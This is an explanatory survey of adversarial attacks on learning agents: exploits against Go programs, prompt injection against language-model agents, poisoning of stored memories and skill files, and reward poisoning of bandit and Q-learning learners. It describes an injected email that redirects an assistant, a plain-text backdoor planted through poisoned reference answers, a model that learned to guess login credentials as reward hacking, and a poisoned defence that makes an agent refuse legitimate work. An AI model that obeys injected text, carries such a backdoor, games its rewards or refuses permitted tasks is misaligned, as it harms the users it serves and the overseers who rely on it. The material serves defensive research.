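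The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs it hadn't trained against. People had more success with the strategy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the strategy against several leading programs, including FineArt, whose code isn't public.

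### Three defences in Go

In response, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, a version of KataGo from May 2023, even without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against this version at 4,096 visits.

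In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then studied three defences. They asked whether the defended programs still made game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid, how much computing power an attacker needed, and whether more search solved the problem.

They first tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more of these positions. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary used a new "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% of KataGo's computing power.

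KataGo's developer added examples of these attacks to its training, but another cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The December version faced a different adversary, so this result doesn't show that the newer version was easier to beat.

The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the Go program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved program. The program played the adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest, to keep its general skill. With enough search, it usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but the final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

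Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had never faced the program's earlier versions. It used less than 5% as much computing power as the program and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. With the defence in place, attacks took more computing power but were still possible.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. It still lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. Even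 the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

Convolution is therefore not the only cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines both designs against the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues cite work in which such a hybrid handled cyclic positions better than an ordinary network but remained vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. Their experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

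Each defence worked fairly well against attacks that the program had already seen but failed against slightly different rings, although human players find all the rings about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, but in their nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences. A way to find weaknesses with less computing power might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied situations where an agent fails, without having to train an opponent. The KataGo experiments tested versions only up to May 2024, so they don't show how well later ones would hold up.

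### Does high average skill make an agent robust?

There are good reasons to expect a very strong player to be hard to exploit. Opponents punish its mistakes throughout training, so the easily exploited ones should disappear. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. Earlier research also suggested that rock-paper-scissors patterns become rarer as players improve.

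KataGo is a counterexample. It had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. In practice, self-play can settle on a strategy that works well against similar opponents but fails against unusual ones.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a discussion on an online forum, argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it. If "superhuman" includes being robust, a program's results against normal opponents can't establish that it is superhuman unless someone has also looked for its weaknesses.

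The same discussion covers whether KataGo has a few faults that more training could fix or an unlimited number of them. The evidence is mixed. Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variations on the ring, which suggests one persistent fault, but the gift attack shows that there are others. Attackers now need more resources, which is a sign of progress, but a new adversary has so far beaten every defence at some level of search.

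Go should be a favourable case for defence because the attacker can only make legal moves, the programs are extremely strong, and playing robustly doesn't conflict with playing well. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in less orderly settings. But these attackers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy of the target and use its network to predict its moves, advantages that other attackers may lack. The results might be different if the attacker had only a few attempts or the target changed in response.

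Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. All the programs in these studies learned in broadly similar ways. Strong poker and Stratego programs use methods designed to get closer to a Nash equilibrium, and some other game programs train against a varied population of opponents. These methods may be more robust, but the Go experiments didn't test them.

In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers froze agents trained to play the fighting game Street Fighter, then trained an opponent to exploit each one. An agent trained in the single-player version was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained against another player. But existing two-player training methods also had difficulty producing strategies that resisted exploitation. By contrast, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a language model became steadily more robust on separate tests as it trained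 against an attacker that was also learning.

Results from zero-sum games don't carry over directly to tasks like driving. A perfect Go player can't be exploited, but Gleave and colleagues note that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in traffic. For example, it is sensible for a car to always brake to avoid a crash, but an aggressive driver can take advantage of this at every junction. Training can't remove this weakness without making the car more willing to risk a crash.

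### Third parties and false messages

An attacker can also act through agents that are neither opponents nor teammates. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such attacks in settings with several parties. An existing defence, PATROL, treats the problem as a Stackelberg game. It works when one attacker faces one target in a zero-sum game and the defender knows about the attacker's agent in advance. Its theory doesn't cover many third parties with their own goals.

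Teams of agents are also vulnerable to false messages, because agents may act on what their teammates tell them. Digital signatures can reveal when someone changes a message in transit, but they don't help against a hijacked robot, which can sign false messages with a valid key.

People may find it hard to check these messages. Standen and colleagues describe DIAL, a training method in which agents learn what to tell each other while they learn how to act. During training, the sender adjusts its messages using information about the receiver's errors, which is passed back through the message. The agents learn to send whatever signals help the team, and these may mean nothing to a human operator.

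The way a team combines its messages also affects how much harm one false message can do. Suppose five warehouse robots estimate how long it takes to get through an aisle. Four report 20 seconds, and a hijacked one reports 220. The average is 60 seconds, which may be enough to send the whole team on a detour. The median, or middle value, is still 20. It stays close to the truth as long as most of the robots are honest and have seen the aisle for themselves. If only the hijacked robot has been there, the others can't check its report.

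## Language-model agents: hostile text and stored lessons

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It becomes an agent when software lets it open web pages, run programs or send messages. An attacker can mislead such an agent by placing a few sentences where it will read them, without tampering with a sensor or computing a perturbation.

### Learning to use tools

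Developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Many then use reinforcement learning to teach it to complete tasks with tools. For a coding task, training might run as follows.

1. The model receives a description of a bug and a list of tools.
2. It writes a request, such as one to open a file, and the surrounding software carries out the request.
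3. The software adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and the model writes its next request.
4. When the model stops, a grader runs the program's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that sequences of requests that earned a reward become more likely.

In a language-model agent, the network is the policy, each request is an action, and the text so far is the observation. After release, emails, web pages, files and tool results become part of that text, so they form the agent's observation channel.

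Behavior that a model learns from faulty rewards can carry over to new settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that some simulated computer environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials during reinforcement learning. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments outside its training, and Anthropic removed the faulty training environments from later runs.

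### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model will read, and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward private messages to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it acts with the user's access rights. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can work on every agent that summarises an inbox containing it.

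This is an indirect injection because the hostile text arrives through a tool, whereas in a direct injection the user types it. Indirect injection has also affected commercial products. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

Injected text works through its meaning, unlike the tiny pixel changes that misled Atari agents. It can be several paragraphs long and in plain view, because people often send an agent to read pages they don't intend to read themselves. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights to write it.

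Injected text also differs from a forged sensor reading because the hostile email really is in the inbox and the mail tool reports its contents accurately. In this respect, the attack is more like the pallet in the warehouse aisle than a false distance reading.

### An attack on a reinforcement learning agent, or a separate class?

The mathematics of observation attacks fits prompt injection well because the agent's weights are frozen, the attacker chooses part of what the agent reads, and the most damaging text is the one that leads to the worst sequence of actions. Attackers can look for such text by practising against a frozen target, as attackers did against KataGo. Shade, a testing tool from the security company Gray Swan, combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its attacks on language-model agents.

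In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) also treat injection as an attack on the agent's policy. The attacker can use the agent's tools without finding a flaw in their code. Nguyen et al. warn that an attack can change which tools an agent uses while its final answer still looks harmless, so a filter that checks only answers would miss it.

The main argument for a separate class is that hostile text can replace the agent's goal as well as misrepresent the world. A language-model agent receives its job as text, in the same input as the web pages it reads. The warehouse robot's goal comes from the rewards in its training, so a forged reading can mislead it about an aisle but can't give it a new job. The weakness doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, since any model that has learned to follow written instructions may follow an attacker's.

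NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists evasion (altering inputs to a trained model) under predictive AI and indirect prompt injection under generative AI. It classifies evasion only as an attack on integrity, but indirect prompt injection as an attack on availability, integrity and privacy. Those three categories make sense for an agent that can delete a file, send a wrong payment or leak a password.

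Treating these attacks as a separate class is more useful for choosing defences, because a smoothness penalty doesn't help a model tell a user's request from a stranger's. The reinforcement learning view is more useful for testing those defences, since it leads testers to consider attackers who adapt to the target and harm that builds up over many actions. The results below depend heavily on the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

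### Success rates in late 2026

Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect injections that it created with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unwanted payment. According to Anthropic, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

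The Claude models ran without defences specific to prompt injection, but with Anthropic's usual filters for dangerous topics. The other companies' models ran in their publicly available versions, with any safeguards those included. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when it operated a computer through the screen. The attack success rate at 15 attempts was 4.1% for that kind of task, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

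Because these attacks are fixed, Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, which Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. Gray Swan trained the original coding version against earlier Claude models. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards are probes that inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second classifier also blocked dangerous actions.

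| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
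| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose sixfold. The increase was even larger for another model, Claude Opus 5, which followed 2.68% of the original attacker's injections and 90.93% of the stronger one's. The simulated walking robots showed the same pattern.

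Anthropic considers the coding tests much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target's task and would risk detection by making 200 attempts. The browsing test is harder for the attacker than real conditions, because its attacks came from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The zero in the last row therefore shows that the safeguards stop attacks that nobody had adapted to them.

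One of Anthropic's other safeguards had an unwanted side effect. When a classifier flags a request as related to hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The classifier didn't divide the requests at random, so Fable 5.1 might still have failed on those sent to the older model.

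On average, about 0.05% of direct prompt injections and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures from August 2026 cited in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct attacks came from an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. OpenAI explains in *GPT-Red* that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means about one indirect attempt in 35 succeeded.

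The success rate of a single attack attempt doesn't determine how often a persistent attacker succeeds. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The gap suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so an average can hide a few tasks in which the agent is almost defenceless.

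Attacks have become harder since then. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded without safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. Four months later, the rates for Fable 5.1 were 2.64% and 0%, though on a different set of test pages. Longer tasks may still give attackers more openings. The security company PromptArmor tests agents on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

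### Separating data from instructions

The defences in these tests try to restore a distinction that the input lacks. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from a tool has no authority. GPT-6 Sol's scores suggest that models learn to rank developers above users better than they learn to give tool text no authority. A model resists a direct injection by keeping to a higher-ranked instruction when the user contradicts it. To resist an indirect injection, it must use a document's contents while ignoring any commands in it, but some legitimate tasks, such as following the steps in a manual, require the agent to do what a document says.

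Probes and action filters sit outside the model, where probes check what comes in and action filters check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic argues that an attacker must defeat both independently. In the coding tests, probes alone stopped about 78% of otherwise successful attempts, but the stronger attacker still got through at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. In the screen test, the probes made no difference, although only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded without them.

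### Agents that store what they learn

An injection that changes one action stops affecting the agent when the task ends, unless the agent stores something from that task. Many language-model agents save notes about past tasks, rules to follow or "skills" (written instructions for a type of work), and the software adds this text to the model's input in later tasks. The agent's behaviour can therefore change while its weights stay frozen, as in in-context reinforcement learning.

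Attackers can corrupt this store in several ways. In AgentPoison, the attacker inserts malicious examples directly into an agent's memory, and the agent later retrieves them when a chosen trigger appears. Other attackers supply only requests or experiences, from which the agent draws the wrong lesson. In the SkillJack study, skills that an agent had formed from poisoned experiences kept working after the researchers removed the original records.

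### A defence that learned to refuse too much

*Self-Evolving Defense* (SED) learns security rules from attacks. After each task, a language model acting as a judge examines what the agent did. If the judge finds harm, another step writes a rule against it, and SED stores the rule for later tasks. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed that an attacker can turn this process against the users it protects.

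The experiment used a simulated version of Slack, a workplace messaging service. A document contained a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent followed it. The judge correctly identified the harm. The right lesson was to ignore requests to change membership when they come from untrusted documents, but SED could write a broader rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe. The agent then refused legitimate requests from its own users.

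The main experiment tested an agent based on the model Nemotron in ten runs, each with five legitimate membership and invitation tasks. With SED's normal memory, the agent completed all 50 tasks. After one poisoned episode it completed 18, or 36%, and refused at least one task in every run. Further poisoned episodes did not increase the effect. Performance on unrelated tasks stayed at 100%, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts, so someone who checked only whether the defence stopped attacks would have missed the problem.

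The effect faded only partly after a period of ordinary use. Success on the legitimate tasks rose to between 60% and 65%, but the rule stayed in memory and the agent still did worse on requests to add several people at once. Some of the rise may be due to chance, since a second batch of poisoned runs scored 52% without any ordinary use.

The attack works only if the agent follows the original injection. Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed it in at least six of eight trials in each of two settings. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never did, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted in a separate banking test. A model that resists most injections is therefore protected most of the time, but an attacker who can try many times needs only one success.

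Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all failed. They couldn't get the attacker's words into a stored rule, bury a useful rule under many others, or make SED merge its rules into an unsafe one. In ten tests, false reports of harm in tool results never misled the judge, which relied on what the agent had done. The judge also detected harm that the researchers had split into innocent-looking steps in all three cases.

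The same failure can happen without an attacker. The judge sometimes classified legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and SED then learned a needless restriction. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

### Reference answers that became a hidden rule

In the second study, the attacker corrupts the feedback that shapes an agent's skills. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines SkillOpt, a program that improves a skill file by trial and error without changing the model's weights. Each round has four steps.

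1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and SkillOpt scores its results against reference answers.
2. A language model called the Analyst studies the failures and proposes edits to the skill file.
3. SkillOpt merges and ranks the edits, and keeps only a few of them.
4. The edited file replaces the old one if it scores higher on a separate set of validation tasks.

The attacker can contribute tasks and reference answers, like any contributor to a shared dataset, but can't modify the model, SkillOpt or the skill file. In the main test, 30% of 400 training questions contained a marker, and their reference answers were replaced with a fixed phrase. The agent's correct answers to those questions therefore counted as failures, and the Analyst looked for a rule to prevent them.

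In all three runs, the final skill file contained a backdoor written in plain text, a rule to give the attacker's phrase whenever the marker appeared. The agent then gave the phrase on all 200 new questions with the marker and on none of the 200 without it. In the one run with a direct comparison, it answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly, compared with 171 for an agent whose skill file came from clean data. The rule's scope varied with its wording. Under one version, the agent responded to almost no marker except the original, while under another it responded to every similar marker in the test.

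Poisoned validation answers can help such a rule pass validation. In a smaller test with 10 poisoned answers among 100 training questions, SkillOpt formed the rule but rejected it when the validation set was clean. It adopted the rule when 5%, 10% or 20% of the validation answers were poisoned. Koh and colleagues tried each level only once. The number of poisoned examples was a poor predictor of success. In one case, 5 among 50 questions worked but 20 among 200 did not.

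A useless rule can also pass validation alongside a useful one. A version of the hidden rule on its own left the validation score at 0.17 and passed 3 times in 10. Together with a helpful edit, it passed every time with a score of about 0.38, almost all of which came from the helpful edit. SkillOpt accepts or rejects all the edits in a candidate together, so its validation doesn't show which one raised the score.

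The same attack failed on spreadsheets. Its goal was to make the agent write a certain phrase in a certain cell while also completing the original task, but no run produced an exact rule. The Analyst could see the marker, the phrase and the cell, but was instructed not to copy details from particular tasks. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, exact rules formed, but the limit on the number of edits removed them in two of the three runs. In the third, the agent wrote the phrase in 32 of 40 marked workbooks. Neither the instruction nor the edit limit was intended as a defence, and an instruction against copying details can also block useful lessons.

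Koh and colleagues found that the agent in an early version of the spreadsheet test could read experiment files containing the target phrase. That version had seemed more successful, but the apparent effect disappeared once they isolated the agent from those files.

### Checking rules before and after storage

Noor and Jiang tested two ways of stopping SED from storing a rule that is too broad. The first borrows an idea from Membrane, another self-evolving defence. It shows the rule writer a legitimate request next to the harmful one, so that the rule has to separate them. The second is an automatic check before storage. It looks for rules that forbid an action regardless of who asked for it, and tests each rule on eight invented but legitimate requests. If a rule is too broad, the rule writer gets up to two chances to narrow it without losing protection against the original attack.

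| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example for comparison | 82% | 72% |
| With the automatic check | 88% | 60% |
| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

Neither fix let any injections through in 60 attempts. The two fixes rank in opposite order on the two models, and on Nemotron the difference is small enough to be chance. The automatic check has the advantage that nobody has to choose an example by hand. It narrowed nine of the ten overly broad rules it found. The agent still sometimes refused a legitimate request that a correctly worded rule allowed, because the request looked like the attack. Membrane's own tests, which used harmful requests rather than tool use, show a similar pattern. When 20% of its lessons were poisoned, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose from 10.8%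 to 15.4%.

Recording where each lesson came from would help an operator clean up after a poisoning attack. SkillJack showed that deleting a poisoned record doesn't remove a skill that an agent has already formed from it, so the operator needs a link from each rule back to its sources. Koh and colleagues propose recording the sources of every edit. They also propose validation runs that leave out one edit at a time, which would expose a rule that adds nothing. Nobody has yet measured how well either proposal works in SkillOpt or how much overhead it adds.

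Stored text is easier to repair than model weights. Deleting the hidden rule reduced its effect from 200 out of 200 cases to none, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 174 out of 200. The three skill files were between 629 and 1,562 words long, so a person could read each one in a few minutes. The rule would be hard to recognise, though, because it looked like an ordinary convention for answering marked questions. In two of the three files, it was also in a section that SkillOpt's instructions protect from routine edits, so later rounds of improvement were unlikely to remove it.

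## False rewards given to agents that keep learning

An attacker who controls a learning agent's rewards can change what the agent learns. Researchers usually measure such an attack by how much reward the attacker alters in total, because heavier tampering is easier to notice. Against some common learners, doubling the length of the attack adds only a fixed amount to this total.

Most of the papers below call these training-time attacks. The theory also covers agents that keep learning after release, but most of the experiments start with an untrained agent. A deployed agent usually has a history of genuine rewards, which can make it harder to mislead.

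### The bandit problem

The simplest learner of this kind faces a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after the slot machine. In each round, the learner chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Its choice doesn't affect which options it has next. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) lists news recommendation, advertising and the allocation of medical treatments among the uses of bandit algorithms.

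A learner has to try every option to find out what it pays, but each try of a poor option costs it reward. An ε-greedy learner usually chooses the option with the highest average reward so far, and occasionally picks one at random. The chance of a random pick typically shrinks over time. The UCB algorithm (upper confidence bound) has no random picks. It adds a bonus to each option's average and chooses the highest total:

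average reward + 3σ √(log t / N)

Here t is the round number, N is the number of times the learner has chosen the option, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the option more often, so the learner eventually returns to a neglected option.

Regret is the expected reward that a learner loses by not choosing the best option every time. A good bandit algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. The algorithm therefore chooses inferior options only about log T times, and this efficiency lets an attacker mislead it with little tampering.

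### Why the cost grows so slowly

An attacker who sees each choice and its true reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it, can steer the learner toward an inferior option, the target. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and lowers every other option's reward until the target looks best. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best option. It settles on the target and chooses the other options only about log T times in T rounds, and the attacker changes rewards only on those occasions.

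For example, suppose a learner chooses between two options over 10,000 rounds. The better option gives an average reward of 0.8 and the worse one 0.5. The attacker lowers the better option's reward by 0.5 whenever the learner chooses it, so its average seems to be 0.3. If the learner still chooses it 200 times, the attacker lowers the rewards by a total of 100. The learner chooses the worse option the other 9,800 times and loses 2,940 in true reward.

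The attacker could instead raise the worse option's reward, but it would have to add at least 0.3 on each of the 9,800 choices of that option, for a total of at least 2,940. The difference between the two methods grows with time. If the number of choices of the better option grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, it reaches 300 after a million rounds. By then, the attacker would have lowered the better option's reward by a total of 150, whereas the other method would have required adding about 300,000 to the worse option's reward.

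This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the gap between the options. If the attacker underestimates the gap and lowers the better option's reward by only 0.2, that option still seems to give a reward of 0.6, and the learner keeps choosing it. The attacker then subtracts 0.2 in almost every round and gains nothing.

### Attackers who must estimate the rewards

Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn the gap as it goes. Against an ε-greedy learner, it keeps its own record of the true rewards and lowers each non-target reward just enough to keep that option's average at least 2β below the target's. The margin β depends on N, the number of times the learner has chosen the target:

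β(N) = σ √[(2/N) log(π²KN²/3δ)]

K is the number of options and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, every option's average true reward always stays within β of its real mean. The target's average can therefore fall by at most 2β by chance, and it remains higher than the other options' averages. With two options, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.025, β is about 0.05 after 100 choices.

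In a simulation with two options whose average rewards differed by 0.1, an ε-greedy learner chose the worse option 6 times in 10,000 rounds without an attack and 9,994 times under attack. A UCB learner chose the worse option 156 times in 10 million rounds without an attack and in all but two rounds under attack. The attacker altered the rewards heavily at the start, which pushed the better option's average so low that UCB rarely chose it again.

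In practice, an attacker may be unable to falsify an early reward by this much. The analysis puts no limit on the size of a single false reward, but many systems record only a click or no click. To make an option with a true click rate of 0.8 seem to have a rate of 0.3, the attacker has to suppress five of every eight clicks.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) presents another attack on UCB and the first lower bound on how much an attacker must change the rewards in total for such an attack to succeed. The attack's total change is within factors of log log T of this bound, so no attack on UCB can succeed with much less. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as ε-greedy. Randomised algorithms can pick a non-target option again however bad it looks, and the attacker may then have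 to alter another reward.

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that works against any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the learner uses. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target option, the attacker lowers the reward by an estimate of how much that option's average reward exceeds the target's, plus a safety margin for errors in both averages. The margins shrink as the attacker observes more rewards, and the total change to the rewards still grows only with log T. This generality makes the attack less efficient. Against UCB, it changed the rewards by much more in total than the attack that Jun and colleagues had designed for that algorithm.

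Some systems collect rewards all day and update the learner at night. An attacker with access to the log can then compute the smallest set of changes that makes the updated learner prefer the target option. Liu and Shroff tested this on 1,000 simulated problems with five options, always targeting the worst option, and every attack succeeded. Measured by the square root of the summed squares, the changes amounted to less than 10% of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, another common algorithm. Earlier, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, did the same to learners that take each user's characteristics into account. Their attacker could pick both the user profile and the option that users with that profile would see.

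### Misleading a learner with an honest history

These estimates assume that the attack begins when the learner does. Suppose instead that the learner has already chosen the better option 9,800 times, with an average reward of 0.8, and that it always picks the option with the highest average over its whole history. An attacker who cannot lower rewards below zero would have to set them to zero 5,880 times in a row to bring that average down to 0.5. This would reduce the rewards by a total of about 4,700, rather than 100.

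This protection depends on the learner giving old rewards as much weight as new ones. A recommender has reason to give recent clicks more weight, because tastes change, but genuine feedback from the past then loses influence sooner. This is why 50 false clicks in a row could raise an item's estimated click rate from 5% to 43% in the earlier recommender example.

### Small false rewards that add up

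In full reinforcement learning, an action also affects which states come next, so a false reward can influence choices made several steps earlier. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for Q-learning, which updates a table of Q-values after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, r is the true reward, and δ is the attacker's change to that reward, which can be at most Δ in either direction. The last term is the highest Q-value available in the next state, s′. An error in one state's estimates therefore spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

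If the attacker adds Δ at every step, the errors add up to Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that, after enough learning, no attack can keep a Q-value further than this from its correct value. They assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

At the warehouse junction, turning left has a Q-value of 0.9 and turning right 0.66, a gap of 0.24. With γ = 0.9, an attacker can shift each value by up to 10Δ. Lowering the value for left and raising the value for right can narrow the gap by up to 20Δ, so the attacker needs a Δ of at least 0.012 to close it. If this is the smallest gap anywhere in the warehouse and Δ is below 0.012, the robot eventually learns the correct policy despite the attack.

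There is also a level above which an attack is sure to succeed eventually:

Δ₃ = [(1 + γ)/2] × the largest gap the attacker must overcome

For the junction, this is about 0.23, so the false bonus of 0.3 in the first example of a learning robot was large enough. These two results don't settle the question for values between 0.012 and 0.23.

The lower threshold leads Zhang and colleagues to suggest, as a defence, designing rewards so that the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. This helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same. For example, multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps tenfold, but an attacker who can falsify a delivery could then add ten times as much.

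### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

A non-adaptive attacker sets false rewards by a fixed rule that depends only on the state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attacker also uses the agent's current Q-values to choose each false reward. In the worst case, the number of steps a non-adaptive attack needs grows exponentially with the number of states, because the agent may take that long to reach a distant state by random exploration.

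The Fast Adaptive Attack by Zhang and colleagues uses false rewards to lead the agent where the attacker wants it. It ranks the target states by their distance from the start and begins with the farthest. Once the agent has learned the wrong action there, the attacker leads it to the next target state without undoing what it has learned. With few target states and large enough false rewards, the attack time grows only polynomially with the number of states. However, with two actions and a 10% chance of a random action, each extra target state multiplies part of the bound on the attack time by 20.

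One test used five positions in a row, with a goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall whenever it was at the left-hand end. A non-adaptive attack that could change rewards by up to 0.2 took about 9,430 steps on average to establish this behaviour, while an adaptive attack that could change them by up to 1 took about 30. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from adapting, because the adaptive attacker could also make larger changes.

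When all attackers had the same limit on how much they could change each reward, adapting helped only if the limit was large. At a limit of 2, the time non-adaptive attacks needed grew exponentially with the length of the row, while the time adaptive attacks needed grew in proportion to it. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better. The attacks still succeeded at 0.1, even though success was guaranteed only above 0.132 for this problem, so the upper threshold is higher than it needs to be.

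The adaptive attacker needs to read the agent's whole table of Q-values at every step. Someone who can only submit ratings or clicks rarely has that access.

### Attacks on deep learners

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a table, and the attacker may know nothing about the network. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) assumes an attacker who sees only the current state, action and reward, and who doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment responds to actions.

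Such an attacker gains little by lowering rewards at random moments. In a task of fixed length, this reduces every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The paper's two attacks instead start from a policy picked at random. In action evasion, the attacker penalises the agent whenever it follows that policy, so the agent learns to avoid one arbitrary action in each state. In action inducing, the attacker penalises the agent whenever it deviates from the random policy, so the agent learns to copy that policy.

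Which attack does more damage depends on the task. In a maze with only one way out, an agent that avoids an arbitrary direction at every junction will probably avoid the one it needs at some point. In an open room, that agent can take another route, but an agent that follows random directions may never find the exit.

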